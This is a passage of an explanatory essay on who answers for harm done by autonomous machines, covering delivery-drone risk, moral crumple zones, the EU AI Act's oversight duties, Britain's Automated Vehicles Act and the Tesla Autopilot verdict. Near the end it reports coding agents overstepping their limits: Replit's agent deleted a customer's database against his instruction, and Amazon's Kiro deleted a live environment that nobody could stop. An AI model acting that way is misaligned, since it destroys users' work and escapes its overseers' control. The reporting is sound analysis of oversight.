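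In each of these, someone depends on the decision-maker. Dependence becomes *domination* if the decision-maker's power is arbitrary, meaning that no effective and commonly known rules constrain it. Douglas and colleagues take an example from the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, in which a company tests robotaxis in a suburb. The passengers depend on the company, but they chose to ride and can hold it to account. Pedestrians and other drivers had no choice about the test, and can keep the cars off their roads only by campaigning for a ban. The company therefore dominates them, within the limits of traffic law.

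Douglas and colleagues think the company's ethical responsibilities can prevent this. The company must reduce the risks, explain its decisions and accept blame if it manages the risks badly. But if these duties exist only in the company's code of ethics, the neighbours still depend on its goodwill, which it can withdraw. Under Douglas and colleagues' definition of arbitrary power, the rules have to be effective, so somebody outside the company must be able to enforce them.

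### What a regulator would have to represent

A regulator who took this seriously would need to know how the risk is distributed as well as the expected number of injuries. Suppose a drone service makes a million landings a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, so it causes one injury a year on average. If it spreads the landings evenly over 100,000 gardens, the yearly chance of an injury in each is about 1 in 100,000. If it uses only 100 gardens near its depot, the chance in each is about 1 in 100. The expected total is the same, but the second arrangement concentrates the risk on a few households, much as one of the planners described earlier might concentrate it on a cyclist.

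So the regulator needs information that an autopilot's estimate for a single lawn does not include. She has to record the risk to each household as well as the total, and which households benefit from the service. She also needs to know which errors the whole fleet would share, because these do not average out. To apply Porter's test, she must record what the flights are for, and might allow a higher risk for medicines than for ornaments.

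She cannot ask everyone for consent, because if each resident had a veto, one refusal would ground the service. She could instead ask what people would accept if they did not know which position they would occupy. In the lane example, someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or either passenger has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, and about 0.067% if it changes lanes. That person would choose the lane change, so here each exposed person also has reason to prefer the risk-neutral rule in advance.

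But real people often know their position. A family beside the depot knows it lives there, and it has no say in a calculation that treats it as equally likely to live anywhere in town. Maheshwari and Nyholm's conditions suggest a more practical substitute for consent. Power over other people's risk is not arbitrary if effective rules known to both sides limit it, or if the people exposed have authorised someone to decide for them and can hold that person to account. The regulator could publish a ceiling on the risk to any household, require the company to report near misses, and give residents the right to have a landing site reviewed. A family that can get a site closed has some control over the risk, even if it never agreed to the flights.

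## The view that responsibility depends on the relationship

A resident who can have a landing site reviewed has a different relationship with the drone company than one who can only complain. Some philosophers think that responsibility depends on such relationships, so nobody can compute it from causes and probabilities alone. Suppose a babysitter and a passer-by both see a toddler wander out of a garden and do nothing. Each could have stopped the child equally easily, so a causal model would give them the same score. But the parents can demand a much fuller explanation from the babysitter, because she agreed to look after the child.

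### Robots as supervised partners

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and the company admitted it bore some responsibility. Three months later, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible".

Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on who supervises the car. In his view, a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent. It pursues goals and follows rules in traffic, under the authority of someone who can stop it, but it cannot discuss criticism or defend what it did. Small children are in a similar position. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If she rakes leaves because the parent asked her to, the two are collaborating, even if she does all the raking. If an adult gets a child to rob a bank and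 supervises the robbery, the adult is responsible, even though the child holds the gun. Nyholm argues that cars and military robots collaborate with people in this way, because people set their goals and supervise them.

That leaves the question of which people. If a driver is actively supervising the car, Nyholm holds the driver responsible. If the manufacturer monitors its cars and keeps updating them, he looks mainly to its engineers. A privately owned car that the manufacturer updates is harder, because the owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer determines how the car drives there. Nyholm does not try to settle such cases, but he proposes five questions to ask about them. They apply to the drone as follows:

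| Question | Answer for the drone |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the machine while it runs by itself? | The overseer during a landing, the company otherwise |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The overseer can abort one landing; the company can ground every drone |
| Whose preferences does its way of operating follow? | The company's |
| Who is best placed to observe its behaviour? | The company, which has records of all the flights |
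| Who understands, at least broadly, how it works? | The engineers, and the overseer if the company has trained her |

Nyholm also considers who owns the machine and what role each person has. Most of the answers suggest that the company is responsible. The overseer is part of the answer to the first two questions, but the second concerns what she is able to do, and with less than three seconds per picture she can stop very little. However, Nyholm does not say how much each question should count, so a company could stress the first two answers and ignore the rest.

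*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also denies that there is a responsibility gap, but for a reason that conflicts with Nyholm's. It calls the gap a mirage that appears when people attribute partial agency to machines. On its account, a machine either has the standing to answer for its conduct or does not, and current systems do not. All the responsibility therefore stays with designers, the organisations that deploy the system, and operators, who must check its output. Nyholm does attribute partial agency to machines, but in his bank robbery example the child's limited agency does not excuse the adult, which shows why partial agency need not create a gap.

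*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies Nyholm's approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. It distinguishes being able to cite the reasons for an action from understanding why those reasons matter morally, and limits accountability to those who understand. An autopilot could cite "flat, dry, no obstacles" as its reasons for landing in a family's garden, but a person would still have to judge whether those reasons were good enough.

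Nyholm accepts that a real responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a robot, or if one appeared on a battlefield from nowhere. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a more realistic case, in which people come to trust an AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner has gone. Nyholm's questions might then fail to identify anyone responsible. The paper suggests developing ways to hold the AI itself accountable, but it is unclear how that would help someone the AI had harmed.

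### Responsibility first, control later

Nyholm looks for people who already have some control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* that people can also take responsibility first and gain control afterwards.

Proponents of this view agree that others can normally make a person responsible for a future result only if she has some control over it. She must know a workable way to achieve it, and be able to monitor progress and step in to bring it about in normal circumstances. For example, the director of a bus company can be responsible for passengers' safety because he can hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected, even though he cannot prevent every terrorist attack.

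Someone who *takes* responsibility needs only a reasonable belief that she can acquire this knowledge and control. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so others could not reasonably hold her responsible for road safety. But if the council fails to act, she may take responsibility for it, and then organise her neighbours or run for the council.

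The drone's overseer could do the same about parasols. She might ask her managers to have customers confirm that children are indoors, and to let her suspend deliveries to a garden. She can reasonably take responsibility for the problem if the managers are willing to listen. If they have already refused, she has no reason to expect any control, and taking responsibility would only mean accepting the blame.

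Taking responsibility resembles making a promise. It commits a person to seeking a result and to gaining the control needed to achieve it. Gaining that control can add burdens. A resident who wins a council seat has to deal with much besides traffic, and her new duties may conflict with her existing ones. The extra control can also bring new dangers. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of geoengineering, which might let people take better responsibility for the climate but could introduce risks that nobody can control.

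For these reasons they think that taking on such a responsibility is usually admirable but optional. It may become a duty if the problem is serious and urgent, or if the person is unusually able to deal with it or closely connected to it, for example because she is partly to blame. The drone company's directors know about the 10% hazard, profit from the flights and can change the camera, so they can hardly treat taking responsibility as optional.

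Van de Poel and Sand say that someone can assign a person a task beyond her control, such as resolving the conflict in the Middle East, but that she becomes *morally* responsible for the result only if she accepts it voluntarily. Writing "responsible for the safety of all landings" into the overseer's job description therefore does not by itself make her morally responsible for their safety.

### Taking responsibility for harm already done

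A bolder proposal is that people can make themselves responsible for harm that has already happened simply by declaring that they are. According to Kiener, both he and the philosopher David Enoch have argued for this view. In an example Enoch takes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Enoch holds that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can take responsibility by an act of will, and ought to. Kiener extended the idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that suitably placed people can take responsibility for the harm these weapons do.

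Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If a stranger on another continent declared herself responsible for the drone accident, the child's parents would be baffled. Kiener now replies that the people in question already had some responsibility, which he calls *strict answerability*. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The stranger meets neither condition, but the lorry driver meets both.

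Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not vanish when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution, but the precautions did not prevent the death, and the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt.

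Unlike Chockler and Halpern's definition, this account does not let a company dilute responsibility by adding reviewers. On Kiener's view, every reviewer who approved the landing would have to answer for the injury, although a small contribution may weaken that obligation. The engineers, testers, regulators and users of an AI system may all be answerable, but the family cannot question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. A person who takes responsibility avoids this problem by giving others permission to hold her answerable.

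She then owes the family an account of what she did and what care she took. She should acknowledge her part, assure them that she takes their child's rights seriously, and perhaps apologise. If everyone already knows that she was careful, a sentence or two may be enough. Doing this does not mean she accepts blame, which depends on whether the inquiry finds a fault.

Whether this is fair depends on who volunteers and why. If the chief executive who chose the cheaper camera meets the parents, explains the choice and replaces the camera, the right person has come forward. If the overseer volunteers because her manager has hinted that she will otherwise lose her job, the arrangement is merely convenient for the company, and her own declaration has made her a moral crumple zone. A forced declaration gives no real permission. Even a voluntary one should not release anyone else, since the others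 were already answerable before she spoke.

### Tutors, assistants and carers

If responsibility varies with the relationship, designers need to know which relationship a machine stands in for. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025), written by more than fifty researchers including Nyholm, proposes that the norms for AI should depend on its role. In its opening example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure in a mental health app but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor.

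Earp and colleagues sort the purposes of relationships into four kinds. *Care* means helping someone because they need it, without expecting a return. *Transaction* is fair exchange, *hierarchy* coordinates people with unequal authority, and *mating* covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each type of relationship requires some of these and may exclude others. For example, people expect care and hierarchy between a parent and a young child, but friends usually avoid keeping track of what they owe each other. In an American sample, such expectations were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting how people judged behaviour in different relationships. Those relationships were all between humans, and Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes people's norms without showing that the norms are right.

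Good teachers sometimes overrule their students, but an AI tutor may lack the authority to do so. Real authority may require the capacity to take moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. Earp and colleagues compare such a tutor to a small girl who orders her older siblings about. She sounds in charge, but they have no duty to obey her. Students may still come to feel that they must obey a capable AI tutor. If they do, the school should have a teacher who is responsible for the tutor's instructions.

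With an assistant, the person has authority over the machine instead. People expect a human subordinate to refuse an unethical order and to take responsibility for refusing. Designers can program an assistant to refuse, but they are then accountable for which orders it refuses. A machine carer raises both problems, for example when the question is whether it should lock the door to stop an elderly man from going out and falling. Earp and colleagues suggest letting competent users decide in advance when the machine may overrule them, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

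The company behind the machine complicates all these roles. A nanny also works for someone else, but her employers are parents who care about the child, whereas an AI provider may have mainly a financial interest in the user. The company behind the companion app Replika, for example, changed users' intimate relationships with its characters without asking the users. After an update, the characters stopped returning sexual advances, and some users were distressed.

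This approach helps less with the drone, because the model mostly concerns relationships between two parties. The customer has a relationship with the company, and the overseer works with the autopilot. But the neighbour's child has no role in either relationship, and she needs protection that does not depend on having one.

### Decisions that people owe one another

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that there are decisions people should not hand over even to a machine that decides exactly as well as they do. She is concerned with judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people their decisions affect. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

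1. Everyone is owed *recognition respect*, the respect due to a person simply for being a human moral agent.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, such as a prison sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight". That person must endorse the judgement for this individual, knowing what it will mean for their life.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
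4. An official who only reports the system's output does not do it either.
5. So handing over such a decision wrongs the person it concerns, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka adds that people who hand over these decisions also harm themselves. A judge who has to pass each sentence keeps having to ask whether the law is just, and may come to think that it should change. Citizens who leave public decisions to software that infers their preferences may stop seeing themselves as responsible for society. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

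One of her supporting points, that AI judges people by statistics and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, is too strong. The 10% figure for hidden hazards is a good reason to abort this particular landing. A fairer claim is that a person should check whether something about the case makes the general figure a poor guide, as an overseer does when she notices toys on the grass.

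Susienka sets aside urgent decisions like those of self-driving cars, so her argument hardly applies to the landing. It applies more naturally at the hospital, if an AI system decides the injured child's treatment.

### A machine that decides better

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 patients at this hospital need a certain operation every year. Doctors deciding alone wrongly refuse it to 40 of them, and the machine to 20. Doctors who see the machine's recommendation and overrule it whenever they disagree wrongly refuse 30, because, like the participants in Douer and Meyer's experiments, they trust themselves too much. If patients had a right to have a doctor decide alone, 20 more of them would be wrongly refused the operation each year than if the machine decided. Those patients would lose far more than recognition, and it is hard to see how the hospital would show respect for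 them by choosing the worse method.

Susienka has a partial answer, since "better" depends on which errors matter. The machine may refuse fewer patients who need the operation only because it approves more who don't, and a person has to decide how to balance the two. This is a good argument for having people set the standard, but not for having them decide every case. Her worry about lost skills is more serious, because doctors who never decide may lose the ability to notice the machine's mistakes. The hospital could reduce that danger by having them judge a sample of cases before they see the machine's recommendation.

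Most of what Susienka values is also possible without the extra errors. A doctor could study the child's case, follow the machine unless she has strong independent evidence against it, and tell the parents herself what she has decided and why she trusts the recommendation here. She would be endorsing a judgement she did not reach alone, as a family doctor does when relying on a specialist. Susienka doubts that human review is enough, because reviewers seldom override a machine and are further removed from the people affected. That criticism is fair for someone who signs a hundred forms an hour, but it applies less to a doctor who has to face the parents.

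Susienka grants that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She also would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, which might appeal to someone who has faced prejudice in human courts. So her argument establishes a loss that a hospital or court should weigh, and it is strongest where the machine is no better than the people it replaces.

### Control over robots that look human

These writers all treat human control over machines as desirable, but Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, doubts that complete control is always a good aim. Philosophers often value self-control for its own sake, but most people think it wrong in itself for one person to control another. Nyholm is concerned that a robot made to look and act like a human being represents one, so wanting to control it completely represents something wrong. He holds this even though the robot does not suffer and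 he does not expect robots to become persons.

When Elon Musk announced a humanoid Tesla robot in 2021, he said people would be able to overpower it easily or run away from it. That is reassuring about safety, but Nyholm thinks having such control over a more lifelike version would be morally troubling. Losing control of the robot would be dangerous, so designers face a dilemma. Nyholm advises them to avoid giving robots a human form unless there is a strong reason for it, as there may be with Kaspar, a robot used in therapy for autistic children.

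The objection is therefore about the robot's shape and gives no reason to remove its off switch. A care robot that nobody can stop might crush a patient's hand, which is much worse than an unpleasant symbol.

Nyholm prefers machines that people can regard as extensions of their own agency, since controlling them is then a kind of self-control. The drone fits this description, and a company that controls its drones shows a sort of organisational self-discipline. But the drones also extend the company's power over the neighbours below, and even perfect control over the fleet would not stop the company from dominating them.

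### What an engineer can use

An engineer can put parts of this view into a design. Before the first flight, she can answer Nyholm's questions with named people and look for cases where a supervisor has no means of stopping the machine. She can give overseers a way to suspend a landing site, so that an overseer who takes responsibility for a danger can gain some control over it. She can keep records that let someone explain an accident to the family, and document the machine's role and which updates would change that role.

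These accounts don't specify how small the chance of a hidden child must be before an autopilot may land, or how much weight each of Nyholm's questions should have. She still needs a limit on risk to make those decisions.

If the view is right, however, the formal definitions leave out who owes an answer to whom. Suppose a father flies his own drone and approves a landing in his garden when there is a 10% chance that his daughter is under the parasol. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, his blameworthiness is 0.10, the same as that of an overseer who approves the landing for a company. But he has a parent's duty to the girl, and the overseer has an employer who may have to answer as well. A modeller could add some of this, for instance by weighting a parent's failure more heavily. A declaration made after the accident is harder to add, because when the chief executive takes responsibility,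 she changes what she owes the family but not the probabilities or equations that describe the landing.

Identifying who must answer for a harm also depends on finding out what caused it, because Kiener's conditions require a person to have contributed to the harm. In one of his examples, a user's settings make a car speed up and crash. A faulty backup system would have caused the same crash a moment later, but it never came into operation, so the user must answer for the accident and the backup's designer need not. The victims can learn which of the two to question only if investigators establish what caused the crash.

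## Assigning responsibility by law before harm occurs

Investigators may need years to establish what caused a crash, and the public usually blames someone much sooner. A law can assign responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. Supporters of such laws also expect them to prevent accidents, because a company that knows it will be held responsible has reason to keep the machine under control. However, a law can also assign responsibility to someone who has very little control over the machine.

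### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can protect an automated system in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure so that the technology still appears sound. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board.

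The plane was an Airbus A330, whose computers normally overrule any pilot action that would make it stall, meaning the wings lose lift. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that measurement, so the system handed control to the pilots and switched off the stall protection.

One of the two junior pilots pulled back on his control stick, which raised the nose. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10, but the angle reached 23. The other pilot tried to take over. Because the two sticks gave no physical feedback, neither man knew that one of them was pushing forward while the other pulled back. At 41 degrees the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the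 nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed, so the right action seemed to trigger the warning. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and everyone on board died.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

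Elish's explanation is that computers had taken over most of the control while the pilots kept all the responsibility. For decades, American rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certifiers treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be judged to have failed.

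The pilots did make a serious mistake, and they had time to correct it, so some of the blame was fair, but Elish objects to blaming only them. She also notes that crumple zones do not always form. By the time the public learned of the Therac-25 overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians largely escaped blame. Elish writes about public perception, not legal liability, but she suspects that perceptions influence courts and that people who believe they were at fault may not use their rights.

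### What naming someone is supposed to achieve

The law should assign responsibility to a party that can change the machine. Suppose a better camera would cost the drone company £300,000 a year and prevent two injuries a year, each leading to £400,000 in compensation. If the company has to pay the compensation, buying the camera saves it £500,000 a year. If courts hold the overseers liable instead, the company saves nothing by buying the camera, and the overseers cannot buy it themselves.

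The company also has to know beforehand that it will pay. If it expects to avoid paying three claims in four, the camera saves it only £200,000 in compensation, less than the camera costs. Unlike the states that met in Geneva over autonomous weapons, the EU and Britain have already passed binding rules that set some of these duties in advance.

### The European duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act imposes special requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build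 them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to implement.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, a tendency called automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
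- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the last four items, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the whole list. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to police and border authorities where the law considers it disproportionate, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

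These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The wording of Article 14 has not changed.

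The Act leaves drones mainly to aviation law, but aviation rule-makers must take the Act's requirements into account. If Article 14 applied directly to the drone, the overseer would need to be able to find out that the camera cannot see under a parasol, and her abort button would have to bring the drone to safety. A separate article requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers and deployers that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

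Article 14 places no legal duty on the overseer herself, which protects her. It also doesn't set a minimum time for looking at a picture or a maximum number of drones she may oversee. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still be affected by it.

### The British company that answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The company must become the car's *authorised self-driving entity* before the car may legally drive itself. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of doing the job. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

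While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. She must still be fit to take over, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The car may signal her to take control, but it must give her enough time to prepare and must handle the situation safely if she does not respond. She becomes responsible for the driving again when that time runs out. These rules address the problem of late handovers described earlier. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

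Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from them, or giving them false safety information, is a crime. Victims do not have to wait for any of this, because under an earlier Act of 2018 the insurer compensates them if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

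A drone law on this model would make the company responsible for the choice of landing spot, and the overseer responsible only for requests she had time to consider. The British model depends on clearly distinguishing machines that drive themselves from those that assist a driver. With an assistance system, the driver is still responsible for everything, even if she seldom touches the wheel. The Act therefore restricts marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't.

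### An American jury divides the fault

That boundary mattered in a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

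In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026), the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share is about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes $243 million in total, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault.

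The victims' experts faulted the car for lacking three features: geofencing to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a court motion that no car in 2019 had all three or could have avoided the crash. It blamed McGee alone, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

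McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since he could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Tesla could also have foreseen that a driver who relied on Autopilot would stop watching, and it could have done something about that. Dividing the fault lets a jury recognise both facts. However, everyone learns the percentages years after the crash, and engineers can't tell from a single figure of 33% how much each missing feature counted.

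The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

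### Shares of responsibility for AI agents

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to agree in advance how to divide responsibility for AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks. One firm may supply the underlying model, another an add-on "skill", and a third the platform. Each component may pass its own safety check and still contribute to harm when an agent combines it with the others.

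Hu and colleagues first define a party's causal contribution, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a difference in probability:

contribution = Pr(harm given what happened) − Pr(harm if the party's relevant decisions are removed)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm. Otherwise its share is 0. The shares must satisfy

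sum of the parties' shares + institutional remainder = 1

The remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap but did not, such as regulators and standards bodies. Every party that made a real and foreseeable contribution gets a share above zero, however complex the system is.

Suppose a software supplier trained the drone's autopilot without any pictures of parasols, the delivery company did not ask customers to keep children indoors, and the overseer approved the landing. The chance of injury was 10%. Hu and colleagues do not specify the size of the remainder, so in this example investigators set it at 20% because the regulator never tested the drone with hidden people.

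| Party | Chance of injury without its decision | Contribution | Share if the overseer could not have known of the hazard | Share if she could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 6% | 0.04 | 53% | 20% |
| Company | 8% | 0.02 | 27% | 10% |
| Overseer | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 50% |
| Institutions | – | – | 20% | 20% |

The overseer's contribution is the largest because aborting would have removed the whole risk. The company can therefore cut its own share from 27% to 10% by emailing her about hidden children, even if she still has less than three seconds per picture. On this reading, the formula produces a moral crumple zone.

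A different reading avoids this. Hu and colleagues say that removing a party's decisions should preserve its role, so investigators could replace the overseer's approval with the decision of a typical careful overseer who has the same three seconds. If a typical careful overseer would approve 95% of these landings, the chance of injury falls only from 10% to 9.5%, so the actual overseer's contribution is 0.005 and her share is about 6%. The law would have to specify which comparison to use, because her share depends far more on that choice than on what she did.

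Calculating any of these shares requires records. Hu and colleagues want parties to document how the components depend on one another before release, test combinations that might run together, and write down each party's obligations and powers to intervene in a "responsibility envelope". While the agent works, logs must record what it does, which tools it uses and what permissions it has. Investigators also need to know what each party knew at the time. Electrek reports that the judge in the Florida case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In a motion filed before the sanction, Tesla said the court had rejected the claim that it withheld evidence in bad faith.

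Hu and colleagues included a small experiment with their proposal. They trained monitoring programs on logs of agents doing tasks such as web browsing and customer service. At each step, the programs estimated whether the attempt was about to fail, and they did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In web browsing, one warning sign was the agent leaving the site to use an outside search engine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a platform operator who failed to restrict where the agent could go.

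That attribution is their own judgement. The definition of contribution requires estimating what would have happened if the operator had acted differently, but the monitor only predicts failure. The experiment is better evidence for stopping agents early than for calculating anyone's share of responsibility.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that keeping such records favours large firms and slows useful products. They reply that distrust holds back AI agents more than the cost of keeping records does. They also accept that people will disagree about how to weigh legal, ethical and professional duties within a share of responsibility, and want the weights written down so others can contest them.

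### Whether liability changes the machine

A company that has to pay for accidents can improve the machine, but it can also buy insurance, pass the cost to someone else by contract, or try to change the law. Suppose the drone company insures against the two injuries a year for £800,000. If the premium is the same with or without the better camera, the company has no financial reason to spend £300,000 on one. If the insurer takes £400,000 off the premium for drones with the camera, the company has a financial reason to buy it. Insurance therefore preserves the incentive to improve the machine only if insurers can tell safer machines from more dangerous ones.

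Contracts work similarly. If the supplier chose the camera and must reimburse the company for injuries, the firm best able to fix the problem pays. But if the supplier is a start-up with no money, it may go bankrupt instead of paying, and the company has less reason to check the supplier's work.

Tesla's history shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of liability. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars in the United States to add controls meant to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. This design change came twenty months before the Florida verdict and followed an investigation by the federal safety regulator. Since the verdict, a Florida senator has proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems, according to Electrek, but it died in committee in March 2026. Electrek also reports that a firm representing Tesla had recently begun lobbying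 on the subject.

Business groups argue that large verdicts make products more dangerous. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have included more. It also says that the features the victims wanted have drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. The point about braking is sound, but the prediction about abandoned features is advocacy that the brief supports mostly with legal argument.

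There is better evidence that liability affects how carefully people use a machine. A 1994 American law freed the makers of small aircraft from most liability for planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents in the exempted planes then became less likely. Owners and pilots, who could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay, flew less at night and took more precautions. A law that moves responsibility from users to companies may therefore make users less careful, at least where they still have much control. This matters less for a passenger in a self-driving car.

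The European and British laws cannot yet provide evidence, because Article 14 does not yet apply and, in 2025, the British government planned to put the 2024 Act fully into effect only in the second half of 2027. Smaller incidents suggest that a lawsuit is not always necessary to get a company to change its product. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database while he had forbidden changes. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would separate test data from live data and make deletions easier to reverse. He may have acted to protect the firm's reputation.

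### Overseers without time or information

Medsker and Virmani are sceptical of laws that merely require a human in the loop. A company that can point to a review step gains a legal defence and somebody to blame. They think real oversight requires people to know why the machine proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse the action, to have time to judge, and to have a power to refuse that the machine cannot bypass.

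The main example is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer assigned Kiro, an AI coding agent, to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. Kiro deleted the service's live environment to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because the engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but nobody could have stopped the agent once it began, and Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes applied only to human engineers.

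Time is the easiest of these requirements to check. Suppose an overseer needs 12 seconds to inspect a picture properly, and each of her thirty drones proposes a landing every four minutes. She receives 7.5 proposals a minute, which would take 90 seconds to inspect, so she cannot inspect them all properly, however conscientious she is. With twenty drones, inspections would take exactly 60 seconds of every minute, leaving no time for breaks or for delays when proposals arrive together, so a safe number is well below twenty. A regulator could require companies to submit this calculation, with inspection times measured in realistic trials, before allowing them to rely on human approval. Experiments would have to test whether people use the extra time well.

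More time does not help the overseer notice a danger that the picture cannot show, such as the child under the parasol. The company can change the camera or the landing sites. If the law instead makes the overseer responsible for that hazard, she can fulfil her duty only by aborting every landing near a parasol.

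## What experiments show about overseers and blame

More time for each picture protects the child only if the overseer uses it. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that developers and users need both control, which enables them to prevent bad outcomes with AI, and accountability, which motivates them to do so. Their theory assumes that people who must answer for a machine will try to control it. A law that relies on juries to blame the right party assumes that people notice who had control. Psychologists have begun to test both assumptions.

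### Overseers with fewer options

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from the drone's camera, with readings such as battery level, wind speed and distance to the next obstacle. Towards the end of each video something went wrong, such as a propeller stopping or the drone flying too close to trees. Ten seconds later the screen showed six actions, including flying higher and landing at once, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one.

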